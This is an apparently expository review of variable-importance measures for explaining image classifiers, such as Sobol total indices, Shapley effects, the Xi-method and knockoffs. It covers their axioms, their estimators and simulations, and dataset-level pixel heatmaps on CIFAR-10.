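A yes-or-no label avoids this problem because the probability of "yes" fixes the whole distribution. With many classes, a similar problem arises. For example, a pixel may help to separate cats from dogs but not trucks from either. If the target is the true probability of "truck", the pixel's τ² is zero even though the pixel carries information about the full label.

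Reyero Lobo and colleagues conclude from their proposition that permutation importance with an unrestricted shuffle also satisfies the minimal axiom. The best possible predictor does not use a feature that adds nothing, so shuffling that feature does not change the predictor's output. With such a predictor, τ² and τ′ would be zero for the same features.

This works only if there is one best predictor, and in the duplicate case there are several. A network can use the left pixel, the right pixel or their average and make identical predictions on real images. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they suggest removing repeated features first. But the assumption is too weak because it still allows the previous section's two pixels, which are always either both bright or both dark. If the label is "bright", each pixel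 is redundant given the other, so the set of important features is empty even though the image determines the label.

The main objection to a conditional zero in heatmaps is that it only means one can drop a single pixel while keeping all the others. People usually read heatmaps to learn about regions, and two black pixels in the heatmap do not mean that one can drop both.

### Zero if the feature is unrelated to the label

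Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object to any method that highlights the wall pixel in the lighting case. Their "statistical association property" requires that any feature given non-zero importance be statistically associated with the label on its own. The converse is not required, so a method that scored every pixel as zero would satisfy the property. Haufe and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient.

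Haufe and colleagues base their argument on how people use explanations. A radiologist who sees a cancer classifier highlight tissue unrelated to cancer may dismiss the classifier as wrong. But if the tissue is a suppressor, the classifier may be right, because it uses that tissue to correct its reading of other tissue. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute to remove that attribute's influence from other features. A bright suppressor would also mislead a scientist looking for new associations. In photographs, they name lighting, weather and objects that block the view as likely suppressors.

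They even question whether a network "uses" such a feature at all. If someone turns up the lamp in the lighting case, the wall pixel and the object pixel brighten by the same amount, and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone edits the wall pixel but not the object pixel, which is what both total indices measure. Both indices therefore lack the property. According to Haufe and colleagues, gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, permutation importance and Shapley values also lack it.

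A measure built on marginal association does have the property. Borgonovo, Ghidini and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining classifiers with measures of statistical association*, define one for their "Xi-method":

ξ = E[ζ(p, p_X)]

Here p is the list of class probabilities over the whole dataset, and p_X is the same list for images in which the feature has the value X. The function ζ measures how far apart the two lists are, for example by summing the absolute differences. It can be any function that is never negative and is zero only when the lists are equal. Since ξ is an average of ζ values, it is zero only if practically all of them are zero, so ξ is zero if and only if the label is marginally independent of the feature. Unlike many older measures of association, ξ does not require the classes to have a numerical order.

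In one of their examples, two independent features are uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 when their sum is at least 1. Each class has probability ½ overall. When the first feature equals x, class 1 has probability x, so the absolute differences from ½ for the two classes add up to |1 − 2x|. Averaging this over x gives ξ = ½ for either feature.

Borgonovo, Ghidini and colleagues compute ξ twice, once with the true labels and once with the network's predicted classes. The first calculation needs no model. Comparing the two results shows whether the predictions reproduce the associations in the data.

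In the lighting case, ξ is zero for the wall pixel with either target, as Haufe and colleagues would want. But the network would do worse without that pixel, and a developer who wanted to simplify the network could not learn this from the zero. In the duplicate case, ξ is the same for both pixels, so it cannot show which one the network uses, even with the predictions as the target.

Pure interactions are a bigger problem for the association property. If the two coin flips were the colours of two patches in an image, the property would require a zero for both, and the heatmap would be black although the patches together determine the label. One could test the pair as a single feature, but with hundreds of pixels one would first have to know which pairs to test. Requiring marginal association would also remove the total index's main advantage over the first-order index.

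### Sharing the credit

The pixels of the nine-pixel block in the previous section were nearly black, although together they determined the output. Measures that share credit avoid this. The best known are Shapley effects, which use a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose the features become known one at a time, in random order. Each new feature receives credit for the rise in explained variance, which is the variance of the average output given the features known so far. Its Shapley effect is its average credit over all orders, divided by the output variance.

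Take a model that outputs X₁, where X₁ and X₂ are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation ρ. If X₁ comes first, it explains everything and X₂ gets nothing. If X₂ comes first, it explains ρ², which leaves 1 − ρ² for X₁. The averages are

1 − ρ²/2 for X₁ and ρ²/2 for X₂

At ρ = 0.9, X₂ receives 0.405, even though the model never uses it.

Shapley values follow from four axioms. The scores must add up to the total, features that contribute equally to every subset must score equally, a feature that contributes to no subset must score zero, and the scores for a sum of two payouts must be the sum of the scores for each. The third axiom guarantees a zero only for a feature that is both unused by the model and unrelated to the other features. X₂ is unused, but it still contributes when it is the only feature known.

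In return, the scores of correlated pixels no longer fall to near zero. For the model that averages nine noisy copies of one signal, each pixel's Shapley effect is 1/9, or about 0.11. For the model that reads only the centre pixel, the effects are about 0.22 for that pixel and 0.10 for each of the other eight. The two models behave almost identically on real images, and their Shapley heatmaps are fairly similar, unlike their τ′ heatmaps. This similarity is an advantage if the heatmap should describe the network's behaviour on real images, but not if it should describe how the network computes its output.

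Verdinelli and Wasserman are not persuaded by the Shapley axioms. They see no reason why importance should add up when features interact, or why the score should depend on the performance of poor models that lack most of the features. They also point out that sharing credit does not remove the effect of correlation. If a model uses one feature and d − 1 others are exact copies of it, each gets only 1/d of the credit, which is close to zero when d is large. An unused feature can also score highly. In their example, the label is γ times the sum of d features that all equal an unused one. They give the unused feature's Shapley value as γ²d², but that is the label's whole variance when each feature has variance 1. Splitting it equally among the d + 1 features gives each γ²d²/(d + 1).

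Proportional marginal effects (Herin and colleagues, 2024) keep the total at one but divide it differently. They start from the total indices and give some orderings of the features more weight than others. With two features, each receives a share proportional to its τ². *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) gives an example in which the output is x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, and x₁ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9. Although x₃ barely affects the output, its Shapley effect is 0.2028, while its proportional marginal effect is 0.0000005.

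This seems to combine shared credit with a conditional zero, but the split changes abruptly when two pixels become exact duplicates. At any correlation below 1, even 0.999, the pixel that the network reads gets all the credit and its neighbour gets none. When the two pixels match exactly, both values of τ² are zero, and the rule for ties gives each pixel half. In the lighting case, τ² is 1 for the object pixel and 0.5 for the wall pixel, so the wall pixel receives a third of the credit, which is more than its Shapley effect of a quarter.

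Computing either measure exactly requires evaluating every subset of the features. Cho and Joseph reduce the work by first selecting the features that matter and sharing credit only among those. Their version also handles noisy data. The q selected features still have 2^q subsets, so for images the method is more practical with a few regions than with individual pixels.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) shares credit in three steps. The method first uses entropic optimal transport to map the correlated features to independent coordinates. It then computes the importance of each coordinate, which amounts to a total index because the coordinates are independent. Finally, it passes these scores back to the original features according to how strongly each feature responds to each coordinate. For linear models with Gaussian features, the result is Genizi's 1993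 formula. In the two-feature model above, it gives the unused feature ρ²/2, the same as its Shapley effect, and in the lighting case it gives the wall pixel a quarter.

Wasserman helped to write both the functional axioms and a measure that violates them. Du and colleagues explain that the measure has a different purpose, which is to show everywhere a signal appears when several features record it. They warn against using the scores to select features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that the measure satisfies the minimal axiom only for the independent coordinates to which the features are mapped, so irrelevant original features can look important. The scores also depend on the choice of mapping.

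### Does the heatmap describe the model or the data?

Much of this disagreement is about what an explanation describes. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) considers this question for Shapley values, which require some way to fill in the features not yet known. An interventional version fills them in without regard to the known features, while an observational version uses values that fit the known features. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the interventional version credits only features the model uses, and the observational version takes the correlations in the data into account. The choice resembles the one between τ′ and τ². The 2020 paper concludes that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application.

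A badly trained network might react to a useless corner pixel. Reyero Lobo and colleagues want to learn about the world and use the network as a stand-in for it, so they regard a positive score for that pixel as an estimation error that should vanish with more data and a better model. A developer about to release that network wants to know that it reacts to the pixel, and the positive score shows this.

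Haufe and colleagues reply that a developer learns too little from the function alone. In the lighting case, the weights +1 and −1 remove noise, but if the features were independent, the same weights would combine two separate pieces of evidence. A developer cannot tell which of these a network is doing without knowing how its features are related. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for computing importance, similarly cautions that scores based on prediction error measure how much a model relies on a feature when that feature is altered in a particular way, and are not general measures of statistical dependence.

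The functional zero is better suited to a post-hoc heatmap of a trained classifier, because the heatmap explains the network's output and a black pixel should mean that the output does not depend on that pixel. Haufe and colleagues' objection applies to the bright pixels. A high τ′ shows that changing a pixel alone would change the output, but a measure of association such as ξ is needed to show whether the pixel is related to the class.

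The table shows the value of each measure in the two cases and for an unread neighbour whose correlation with the pixel the network reads is 0.9. The target is the network's output, which has variance 1, except for ξ, where the target is the predicted class. For disentangled importance, the values for exact duplicates are limits as the correlation approaches 1.

| Measure | Wall pixel that records lighting | Left pixel, which the network reads | Right pixel, its unread exact duplicate | Unread neighbour, correlation 0.9 |
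|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal total index τ′ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional total index τ² | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Xi-method's ξ | 0 | positive | positive | positive |
| Shapley effect | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Disentangled importance | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.405 |

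## Simulation: estimating the indices where the right answer is known

The values in the table above come from formulas, which exist only for simple models. For a trained network, one has to estimate the indices from data, which is much easier for the marginal index τ′ than for the conditional index τ². Simulations in which the true indices are known show how accurate the estimates are.

### Swapping values between samples

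Hahn and colleagues estimate τ′ from the trained network and a dataset, without assuming a distribution for the features. For one feature, the algorithm is:

1. Pick two different samples, k and l, at random from the dataset.
2. Compute the network's output for sample k.
3. Replace the feature's value in sample k with its value in sample l, and compute the output again.
4. Square the difference between the two outputs.
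5. Repeat this for n random pairs, average the squares and halve the result.

Writing x for the feature and R for the remaining features, the estimate is

τ̂′ = (1/2n) × Σ [g(xₗ, Rₖ) − g(xₖ, Rₖ)]²

where the sum runs over the n pairs. Hahn and colleagues divide by 2(n − 1) instead of 2n, which makes almost no difference when n is large.

All the features can share the same pairs, so the output for sample k needs computing only once per pair. With d features, n pairs require n(d + 1) model evaluations in total. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, so 20,000 pairs require about 61 million evaluations.

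One can also use every ordered pair of n samples instead of a random selection:

τ̂ᵁ = 1/(2n(n − 1)) × Σ [g(xₗ, Rₖ) − g(xₖ, Rₖ)]², summed over all k ≠ l

Statisticians call such an average over all pairs a U-statistic. Hahn and colleagues note that it is unbiased and approximately normal for large n, which helps with confidence intervals. But it needs n + n(n − 1)d evaluations, or about 1.2 trillion for 20,000 of these photographs. Using random pairs also gives an unbiased estimate if one divides by 2n, so the U-statistic only adds precision.

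The number of pairs needed depends on how often swapping the feature changes the output. For a Gaussian feature that enters the output linearly, the standard error is √(2/n) of the index, or 1 per cent with 20,000 pairs. If a swap changes the output in only one pair in 1,000, always by the same amount, the standard error rises to about 22 per cent. If it does so in only one pair in 10,000, there is a 14 per cent chance that none of the 20,000 pairs shows a change. The pixel then gets an index of exactly zero and looks completely black, as a pixel that the network never uses always does.

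### Two tests with independent inputs

Hahn and colleagues first tested the algorithm on the Ishigami function, a common test case in sensitivity analysis:

g = sin(x₁) + 7 sin²(x₂) + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin(x₁)

The three inputs are independent and uniform between −π and π. Alone, x₃ explains none of the output's variance, because sin(x₁) averages to zero, but it controls how strongly x₁ affects the output. Integration gives normalised total indices of 0.558 for x₁, 0.442 for x₂ and 0.244 for x₃. Their sum, 1.244, is the mean dimension.

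The researchers trained a small network on 48,000 examples of the function's inputs and outputs and applied the estimator to the network. Over 20 runs, the estimated mean dimension averaged 1.241, with a standard deviation of 0.0066. The estimate was close to the true value even when they used about 200 samples for both training and estimation. Changing the network's activation function from ReLU to the hyperbolic tangent gave very similar results.

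They then added seven dummy inputs unrelated to the output and retrained the network. The dummies should have indices of zero and leave the mean dimension unchanged. Hahn and colleagues describe the result as similar but give no figure. Individual indices for the dummies would have been a more direct test, since the sum could be correct even if the dummies had small positive estimates and the other estimates were slightly low.

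Their other test used Level E, a computer model of the radiation dose people might receive from buried nuclear waste. It has 12 uncertain inputs, such as the speed of groundwater and the length of a rock layer. A network trained on 50,000 runs of the model explained 97.4 per cent of the output variance. The exact indices are not known, but Hahn and colleagues found that their estimates agreed with earlier studies of the original model.

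They report a mean dimension of about 2.10, but the normalised indices in their table add up to 2.01, and rounding can't explain all of the difference. They also name the first and fourth inputs as the most important. In the table, the highest scores are 0.66 for the twelfth input, the stream flow rate, and 0.63 for the fourth, the water velocity in the first rock layer. The first input, the containment time, scores 0.00. Both discrepancies look like slips in the text, and a mean dimension of either 2.10 or 2.01 indicates strong interactions.

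The inputs were independent in both tests, so τ² and τ′ were equal. The results confirm that the algorithm and the networks worked, but they don't show what happens with correlated inputs.

### Swaps that take the network outside its data

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) objects to swapping values without regard to the other features. The swapped samples often lie where the model had little or no training data, so its outputs there can be almost anything.

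Swapping one of two neighbouring pixels often produces a difference in brightness that is rare in real images. Suppose the two pixels have Gaussian brightness with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.14 in real images and 1.41 after a swap. About 76 per cent of the hybrids have a difference of more than three times the standard deviation in real images, compared with 0.3 per cent of real images.

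The network's output on such hybrids can dominate the index. Suppose one network outputs X₁ and another outputs X₁ + (X₁ − X₂)². On real images the extra term averages only 0.02, and the two outputs are almost perfectly correlated. Yet τ′ is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂ with the first network, and about 7 and 6 with the second. The extra term barely affects τ², because a value drawn to fit X₁ keeps the difference X₁ − X₂ small.

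The estimator still correctly measures how the second network's output responds to swaps. But when the target is the label, the network's behaviour on hybrids can make the estimate wrong no matter how many pairs are used.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* offers a partial defence for labels, which is that a well-trained network should learn to ignore features that add nothing, as the best predictor does. This defence covers only useless features, and training penalises errors on real data, not on hybrids. With a correlation of 0.99, the penalty for the unwanted term in the second network would be small.

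### Four routes to τ²

Hooker and colleagues say in their paper's subtitle that variable importance "Requires at least One More Model". For τ², this extra model can either predict the target without the feature or describe how the feature varies given the other features.

**Refitting** means training a new model without the feature and measuring how much the prediction error rises. If the target is the network's output, the new model's mean squared error estimates τ². This estimate tends to be too high, because any weakness in the new model adds to the error.

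**Conditional draws.** One can keep the original model and replace the feature with a value that fits the others. A simple way is to predict the feature from the remaining ones and add the prediction error from another sample chosen at random. This gives correct draws if the distribution of the errors doesn't depend on the remaining features, which is true for Gaussian data. In photographs, a pixel is easier to predict in a smooth sky than near the edge of an object, so errors borrowed from other images will often be too large or too small.

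*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) develops this into a method called Sobol-CPI, which averages the model's output over K conditional draws before comparing it with the label. The average varies around its mean with 1/K of the variance of a single output, so the error rises by (1 + 1/K) times τ². Multiplying this rise by K/(K + 1) gives τ². With a single draw, the correction halves the rise, as in Jansen's identity.

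Reyero Lobo and colleagues also prove that the method is "doubly robust", meaning that a feature that adds no information about the label scores zero if either the model ignores it or its replacement values are drawn correctly. If the model ignores the feature, bad draws can't change its output. If the draws are correct, the replacement relates to the label and the other features just as the original did, so even a bad model makes the same average error with either value.

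This helps less when the target is the output of a network that reads one of two matching pixels. The correct τ² for that pixel is zero, but the network uses the pixel, so draws that don't match the neighbour exactly give a positive score.

**Reweighting.** One can also swap values at random and correct the average with weights. Plischke, Borgonovo and Prieur (2025), in *Knockoff’ed Total Indices*, describe a weight called the density quotient. It is the probability density of the hybrid in the real data, divided by its density under random swapping:

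w = p(X′, R) / (p(X′) p(R))

τ² is then half the average of w[g(X′, R) − g(X, R)]². The weight w is zero for a hybrid that can't occur, and 1 everywhere if the features are independent. In an engineering simulation, the analyst chooses the input distribution and may be able to calculate w, but for photographs w has to be estimated.

Strong correlation also reduces the effective sample size. For Gaussian features, if the other features explain 99 per cent of a feature's variance, the effective sample size is only about 1 per cent of the number of pairs, or roughly 200 for 20,000 weighted pairs.

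A knockoff is an artificial copy of a whole sample. Exchanging any set of features between samples and their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so a real image with one pixel from its knockoff has the same distribution as a real image. Plischke and colleagues report that, with knockoffs, the usual swapping algorithm works for correlated inputs without modification.

However, Jansen's identity also requires the new value to be independent of the old one given the other features, and the definition of a knockoff doesn't guarantee this. An exact copy of every image is a valid knockoff, but swapping in its pixels changes nothing, so every estimated index would be zero. The copies must differ from the originals by the right amount, which can be hard to achieve for all features at once.

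### One theorem for the different routes

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* proves that several of these methods estimate the same quantity under squared error. This challenges the common view that refitting and swapping are not comparable because refitting examines the training procedure and swapping examines a fixed model. Their estimates can still differ in a finite sample, but they are equal with perfect models and unlimited data.

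In an example from Du and colleagues, the label is Y = 5X₁ + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and the features are Gaussian with variance 1. X₂ does not affect the label but has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁. The correct τ² is 25 × (1 − 0.8²) = 9 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. In the table, g is the average label given all features, h is the average label given R, and X* is a conditional draw. The values follow from the formulas.

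| Expression in the theorem | Value for X₁ | Value for X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of Y given R, averaged over R | 10 | 1 |
| E[(h − g)²] | 9 | 0 |
| Error of a model refitted without the feature, minus error of g | 10 − 1 = 9 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| The same, with h computed by averaging g over all conditional draws | 10 − 1 = 9 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| K/(K + 1) × (error of the average over K draws − error of g), for K = 100 | (100/101) × (10.09 − 1) = 9 | 0 |
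| Half of (error of g with X* − error of g) | (19 − 1)/2 = 9 | 0 |
| Variance of Y × loss of explained share without the feature | 26 × (25/26 − 16/26) = 9 | 0 |

The first line doesn't match the others. The variance of the label given R has two parts:

E[Var(Y | R)] = E[Var(g(X, R) | R)] + E[Var(Y | X, R)]

The first part is τ², and the second is the noise that remains when one knows every feature. One has to subtract this noise, or X₂ scores 1 although it adds nothing. The paper defines the index by the first line and states that the equalities hold without its assumption about noise, but its proof shows only that the later lines are equal to each other. Du and colleagues prove the correct version, which uses the variance of g instead of the variance of Y.

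The mistake shouldn't affect the paper's experiments, because their estimators are based on the other lines. It also doesn't affect a heatmap that explains the network's output, because the output has no noise once the image is fixed.

In the same example, unrestricted swaps of X₁ raise the error from 1 to 51, and half the rise is τ′ = 25. Gaussian knockoffs have an adjustable setting s, half the mean squared difference between a feature and its copy. Swapping X₁ with its copy gives an index of 25s. If X₁ and X₂ share the same s, any value up to 0.4 is valid, but only s = 0.36 gives the correct index of 9. The largest value makes the copies as different from the originals as possible and gives an index of 10.

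### Simulations with correlated inputs

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* reports a simulation with two Gaussian features that have a correlation of 0.6 and an output that depends only on the first. With 10,000 samples and 100 repetitions, SAGE, a Shapley-based score, gave the unused feature a clearly positive importance. This was not an estimation error, because the formula in the previous section gives exact shares of 0.82 for the used feature and 0.18 for the unused one.

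A larger simulation in the same paper used ten Gaussian features, X₀ to X₉, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours that falls off with distance. The output was

Y = X₀ + 2X₁ − X₄² + X₇X₈

The correct indices can be worked out for this formula, and they show that the choice of index affects the ranking as well as the size of the scores.

| Feature | τ² | τ′ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.88 | 4 |
| X₄ | 1.44 | 2 |
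| X₀ | 0.64 | 1 |
| X₇ and X₈ | 0.47 each | 1.36 each |
| X₂, X₃, X₅, X₆ and X₉ | 0 | 0 |

X₀ ranks above X₇ and X₈ by τ² but below them by τ′. One reason is that X₀ is at the end of the row and has only one neighbour to predict it, so correlation lowers its τ² less. Correlation also raises τ′ for the product X₇X₈.

The researchers fitted a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, to 5,000 samples and repeated the experiment at least 50 times. Refitting, conditional draws and Sobol-CPI gave similar scores for an important feature, as the theorem predicts. These three methods and permutation importance gave an unused feature scores of about zero. Only SAGE and two measures of how well a feature alone predicts the output gave it a positive score. The conclusions were similar with random forests, support vector regression and neural networks.

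Du and colleagues ran their example at correlations of 0.2 and 0.8, with 2,000 samples, random forests of 500 trees and 100 repetitions. In theory, τ² for X₁ falls from 24 to 9 as the correlation rises, and the refitting score did shrink. The normalised score that Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend also shrank, although in theory it stays at 25 in a linear model. The random forests probably caused this, since they approximate a straight line with steps and had to learn both the full and the reduced model from limited data.

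The 90 per cent confidence intervals for the refitting scores of unused features contained the true value of zero in 94 to 99 per cent of runs. However, this check covered only features independent of X₁. It left out the harder case, X₂, which is unused but strongly correlated with X₁ and is the most like a neighbouring pixel.

Another of their examples includes interactions:

Y = 1.5X₁X₂ + noise if X₃ is positive, and X₄X₅ + noise if X₃ is negative

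Here X₁ is correlated with X₂, and X₄ with X₅. When both correlations rise from 0.2 to 0.8, the exact τ² for X₁ falls from 1.08 to 0.41, while τ′ rises from 1.17 to 1.85. For X₃, which is independent of the other features, both indices rise from 0.85 to 1.37. At a correlation of 0.8, X₃ is therefore the most important feature by τ², but X₁ and X₂ are the most important by τ′.

The estimates of Du and colleagues' own measure, disentangled importance, were in the order they had derived but somewhat too low. When they replaced the random forest with the true function, the estimates agreed with the theory. This is encouraging for heatmaps of a network's output, because the function to be explained is the network itself and does not need to be estimated.

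*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) gives an example in which a popular importance score ranks features wrongly. The label is X₁ + X₂ plus noise, and three other features have no effect. All pairs of features have a correlation of 0.8, except X₁ and X₂, whose correlation is 0.5. Fröhlich and colleagues trained random forests on 1,000 samples and used the forests' built-in importance score, which credits a feature with the improvement from each split on it. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the three features with no effect scored higher than X₁ and X₂.

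This is because each useless feature has a correlation of 0.92 with X₁ + X₂, while X₁ and X₂ have only 0.87 each, so a tree that splits on one feature at a time often does better with a useless one. Both total indices would rank the features correctly, since they are zero for the three useless features, while X₁ and X₂ each have a τ′ of 1. But the τ² of X₁ and X₂ is only 0.044 each, or 1.5 per cent of the variance of X₁ + X₂. Even with perfect models, a refitting estimate of τ² from 1,000 test samples would have a standard error of about 0.013, because the noise in the label is much larger than τ².

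### What is feasible for thousands of pixels

Of these methods, only the estimator of τ′ is straightforward to use with thousands of pixels. Hahn and colleagues applied it to three image classifiers with 3,072 features each. It requires no further model, and its evaluations are independent of each other, so a graphics processor can run many at once.

Refitting would take 3,072 new models, each trained without one colour value of one pixel. Even then, random differences between training runs could easily hide small effects, such as the τ² of 0.0014 for a single pixel in the earlier block of nine similar pixels. Refitting is more realistic for a few large regions.

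Conditional draws require predicting each of the 3,072 values from the other 3,071. If we treat the pixels as Gaussian, a single matrix calculation can replace 3,072 separate models, because the inverse of the covariance matrix contains the prediction formula and the remaining variance for every value. An ordinary computer can easily invert a matrix with 3,072 rows if there are enough images to estimate it, and the swaps then take about as much computation as they do for τ′.

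Inaccurate draws bias the estimate. Suppose a pixel enters the output with a coefficient of 1 and has a variance of 0.02 given the other pixels. If the draws have the right variance but their means have a mean squared error of 0.02, the estimate is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02)/2 = 0.03, which is 50 per cent above the true value of 0.02. The better the neighbours predict a pixel, the more such errors matter, and adding more pairs doesn't reduce them.

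The density quotient is the least practical option for whole images, because it needs a reliable ratio of probability densities in 3,072 dimensions. Knockoffs are more promising, since one artificial copy of each image supplies replacements for all its pixels, but a generator that makes suitable copies of photographs would first have to be built. Plischke and colleagues' conference abstract also gives no numerical results.

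Another option is to change the features. Fel and colleagues draw the masks for their single-image heatmaps independently, so τ² and τ′ are equal and they don't need a conditional model.

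## Heatmaps over a whole dataset of images

Hahn and colleagues made heatmaps of photographs by applying the swap estimator to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 images in ten classes, including cars, deer and horses. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 features.

### Three networks on CIFAR-10

Hahn and colleagues trained one small network, LeNet-5, and two very deep ones, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101. LeNet-5 is a 1990s design with two convolutional layers. The deeper networks each have more than 100 layers, with extra connections that skip intermediate layers. All three learned to classify every training image correctly. On new images, LeNet-5 was wrong about 30 per cent of the time and the deeper networks about 20 per cent. The best results in 2022 were already much better.

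Hahn and colleagues chose −log p, the loss that training tries to reduce, as the target. Here p is the probability that the network gives to the image's true class. The target therefore depends on both the network's output and the true label, and a bright pixel is one whose value affects how wrong the network is.

The logarithm gives some images far more weight than others. If a swap changes the true class's score by a small amount δ and leaves the other scores alone, the loss changes by about (1 − p)δ, where p is the probability the network gives the true class. The change is 0.01δ when p is 0.99 and 0.9δ when p is 0.1. Because the index squares these changes, an image with p = 0.1 counts 8,100 times as much as one with p = 0.99 for the same δ, so the heatmaps mostly describe images for which the network gives the true class a low probability.

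Hahn and colleagues report 20,000 "finite changes" (changes in the loss after a swap). This is almost certainly the number per feature, although they do not specify whether it is that or the total. A total of 20,000 would leave six or seven swaps per feature, with a standard error of more than half the index even for a Gaussian feature in a linear model. Hahn's doctoral thesis, *Interpretability & Explainability of Black-Box Models* (2022), includes an earlier version of the paper and code for the same kind of swap. For each feature, the code goes through 9,999 pairs of test images and swaps the feature in both directions, which makes 19,998 altered images, although the printed version uses only half of them.

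The thesis calculations took 29 minutes for LeNet-5, just under three hours for ResNet-101 and almost seven hours for DenseNet-121 on one graphics card. A dataset heatmap is therefore practical for small photographs, but the computing time rises quickly with resolution because each additional pixel adds three features.

Hahn and colleagues made a heatmap of τ′ for each colour channel and another that averaged the three channels at each position. The average is not the index of the whole pixel, which requires swapping all three values together. If the three channels always matched and a network used their mean, dilution would reduce each channel's τ′ to a ninth of the whole pixel's index. If the network instead used red minus blue, swapping the whole pixel would change nothing, but the pixel would still be bright in the averaged heatmap.

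In all three networks, the centre of the image scored high and the border low, and the three colour channels had similar patterns. The band of near-zero values around the edge was considerably wider for LeNet-5 than for the deeper networks. Hahn and colleagues attribute the high values in the centre to the objects usually being in the middle of the photograph. They suggest that the narrower band in the deeper networks could indicate a more complex decision process that uses more of the image.

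### Other explanations for the dark border

Centred objects are a plausible cause, but there are others.

Pixels that vary less across photographs tend to have a lower τ′, even if the network gives them the same weight as other pixels. CIFAR-10 photographs fill the whole frame, so the effect should be weaker for them than for centred digits with black corners. Dividing each index by the pixel's variance would show how large the effect is. Variance cannot easily explain why LeNet-5 has the widest dark border, since all three networks classified the same photographs.

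A swap often makes an image unnatural by leaving an isolated speck of the wrong colour. The networks may differ in how strongly they react to such specks, which could contribute to the differences between their heatmaps. The specks are less likely to explain the dark border, because backgrounds tend to be smoother than objects, so a speck should stand out more near the edge than in the centre. Replacement values that fit the neighbouring pixels would show whether the specks affect the heatmaps, but they would give τ² instead of τ′.

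**The design of the network.** A convolutional layer slides its filters across the image, and fewer filter positions cover a pixel near the edge than one near the center. The usual LeNet-5 has 5 by 5 filters that never extend beyond the edge. In the first layer, one filter position covers a corner pixel and 25 cover a central pixel. After the second layer, the corner pixel has one route to the final grid of features, and only the central 8 by 8 pixels have the maximum of 625. The deeper networks usually add a margin of zeros around the image, so their border pixels lose fewer routes.

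This last explanation accounts for both the dark border and its greater width in LeNet-5, wherever the objects are. The heatmap would still correctly show that the network depends little on the border, but the reason would be the layout of its filters, not anything it had learned about photographs. A simple check would be to compute the same heatmap for a LeNet-5 with random weights. If the border were just as dark, training could not be the cause. Shifting the objects away from the centre and retraining the network would test Hahn and colleagues' preferred explanation.

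Hahn and colleagues also compared the three networks' heatmaps only by eye, with no rank correlations and no second training run to show how much a heatmap changes by chance. They did not include a gradient or perturbation method as a baseline. The thesis version of the paper has no τ′ heatmaps, and their July 2022 preprint has no later version. A natural baseline would be the average squared slope of the loss in each pixel, similar to the dataset map in *AGOP as Explanation*. If this looked the same as the τ′ heatmap, it would give the same information with much less computation.

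### Heatmaps for two ways of training

Another chapter of Hahn's thesis does compare heatmaps numerically, but those heatmaps show a measure of association, not a total index. The chapter is about two training methods, called optimisers. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent adjusts one network in small steps to reduce its loss. Replicated stochastic gradient descent trains several copies at once and pulls them towards their average. It is designed to find solutions where small changes to the network's parameters barely affect the loss, because such solutions often work better on new images.

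Hahn trained a LeNet on CIFAR-10 with each optimiser, using three copies for the replicated version. Both networks classified all the training images correctly. The ordinary network misclassified 27.7 per cent of the test images and the replicated one 25.3 per cent.

The heatmaps show a version of the Xi-method's ξ that measures how strongly each pixel is associated with the loss:

ξ = E[max |F(y) − F_X(y)|]

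F(y) is the share of all images with a loss of at most y, and F_X(y) is the same share among images in which the pixel has the value X. The maximum is over all values of y. Hahn estimated it without altering any images, by sorting each pixel's values into bins and comparing the losses in each bin with the losses overall.

Two rank correlations measure how well the networks' heatmaps agree. Both are 1 if the networks rank the pixels identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The Savage version gives more weight to the most important pixels.

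| Images used | Spearman correlation | Savage correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.907 | 0.943 |
| Correctly classified images | 0.891 | 0.927 |
| Misclassified images | 0.152 | 0.195 |
| Horses | 0.294 | 0.418 |

Over all images, mostly the same pixels were important for both networks, but their scores had very different ranges. The ordinary network's scores ran from about 0.062 to 0.070, so its pixels all scored nearly the same. The replicated network's scores ran from about 0.02 to 0.055. Colouring each heatmap from its own lowest score to its highest hides this difference.

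The low correlation for misclassified images may largely be noise. Even a pixel unrelated to the loss gets a positive score, because the losses in a bin never match the overall distribution exactly. With m images in each of K equal bins, its expected score is about

0.87 × √((1 − 1/K)/m)

With Hahn's choice of bins, this is about 0.013 for all images, 0.025 for the horses and 0.033 for the roughly 2,800 images that the ordinary network misclassified. Hahn gives the small sample as a possible reason that the heatmaps for misclassified images have no visible structure.

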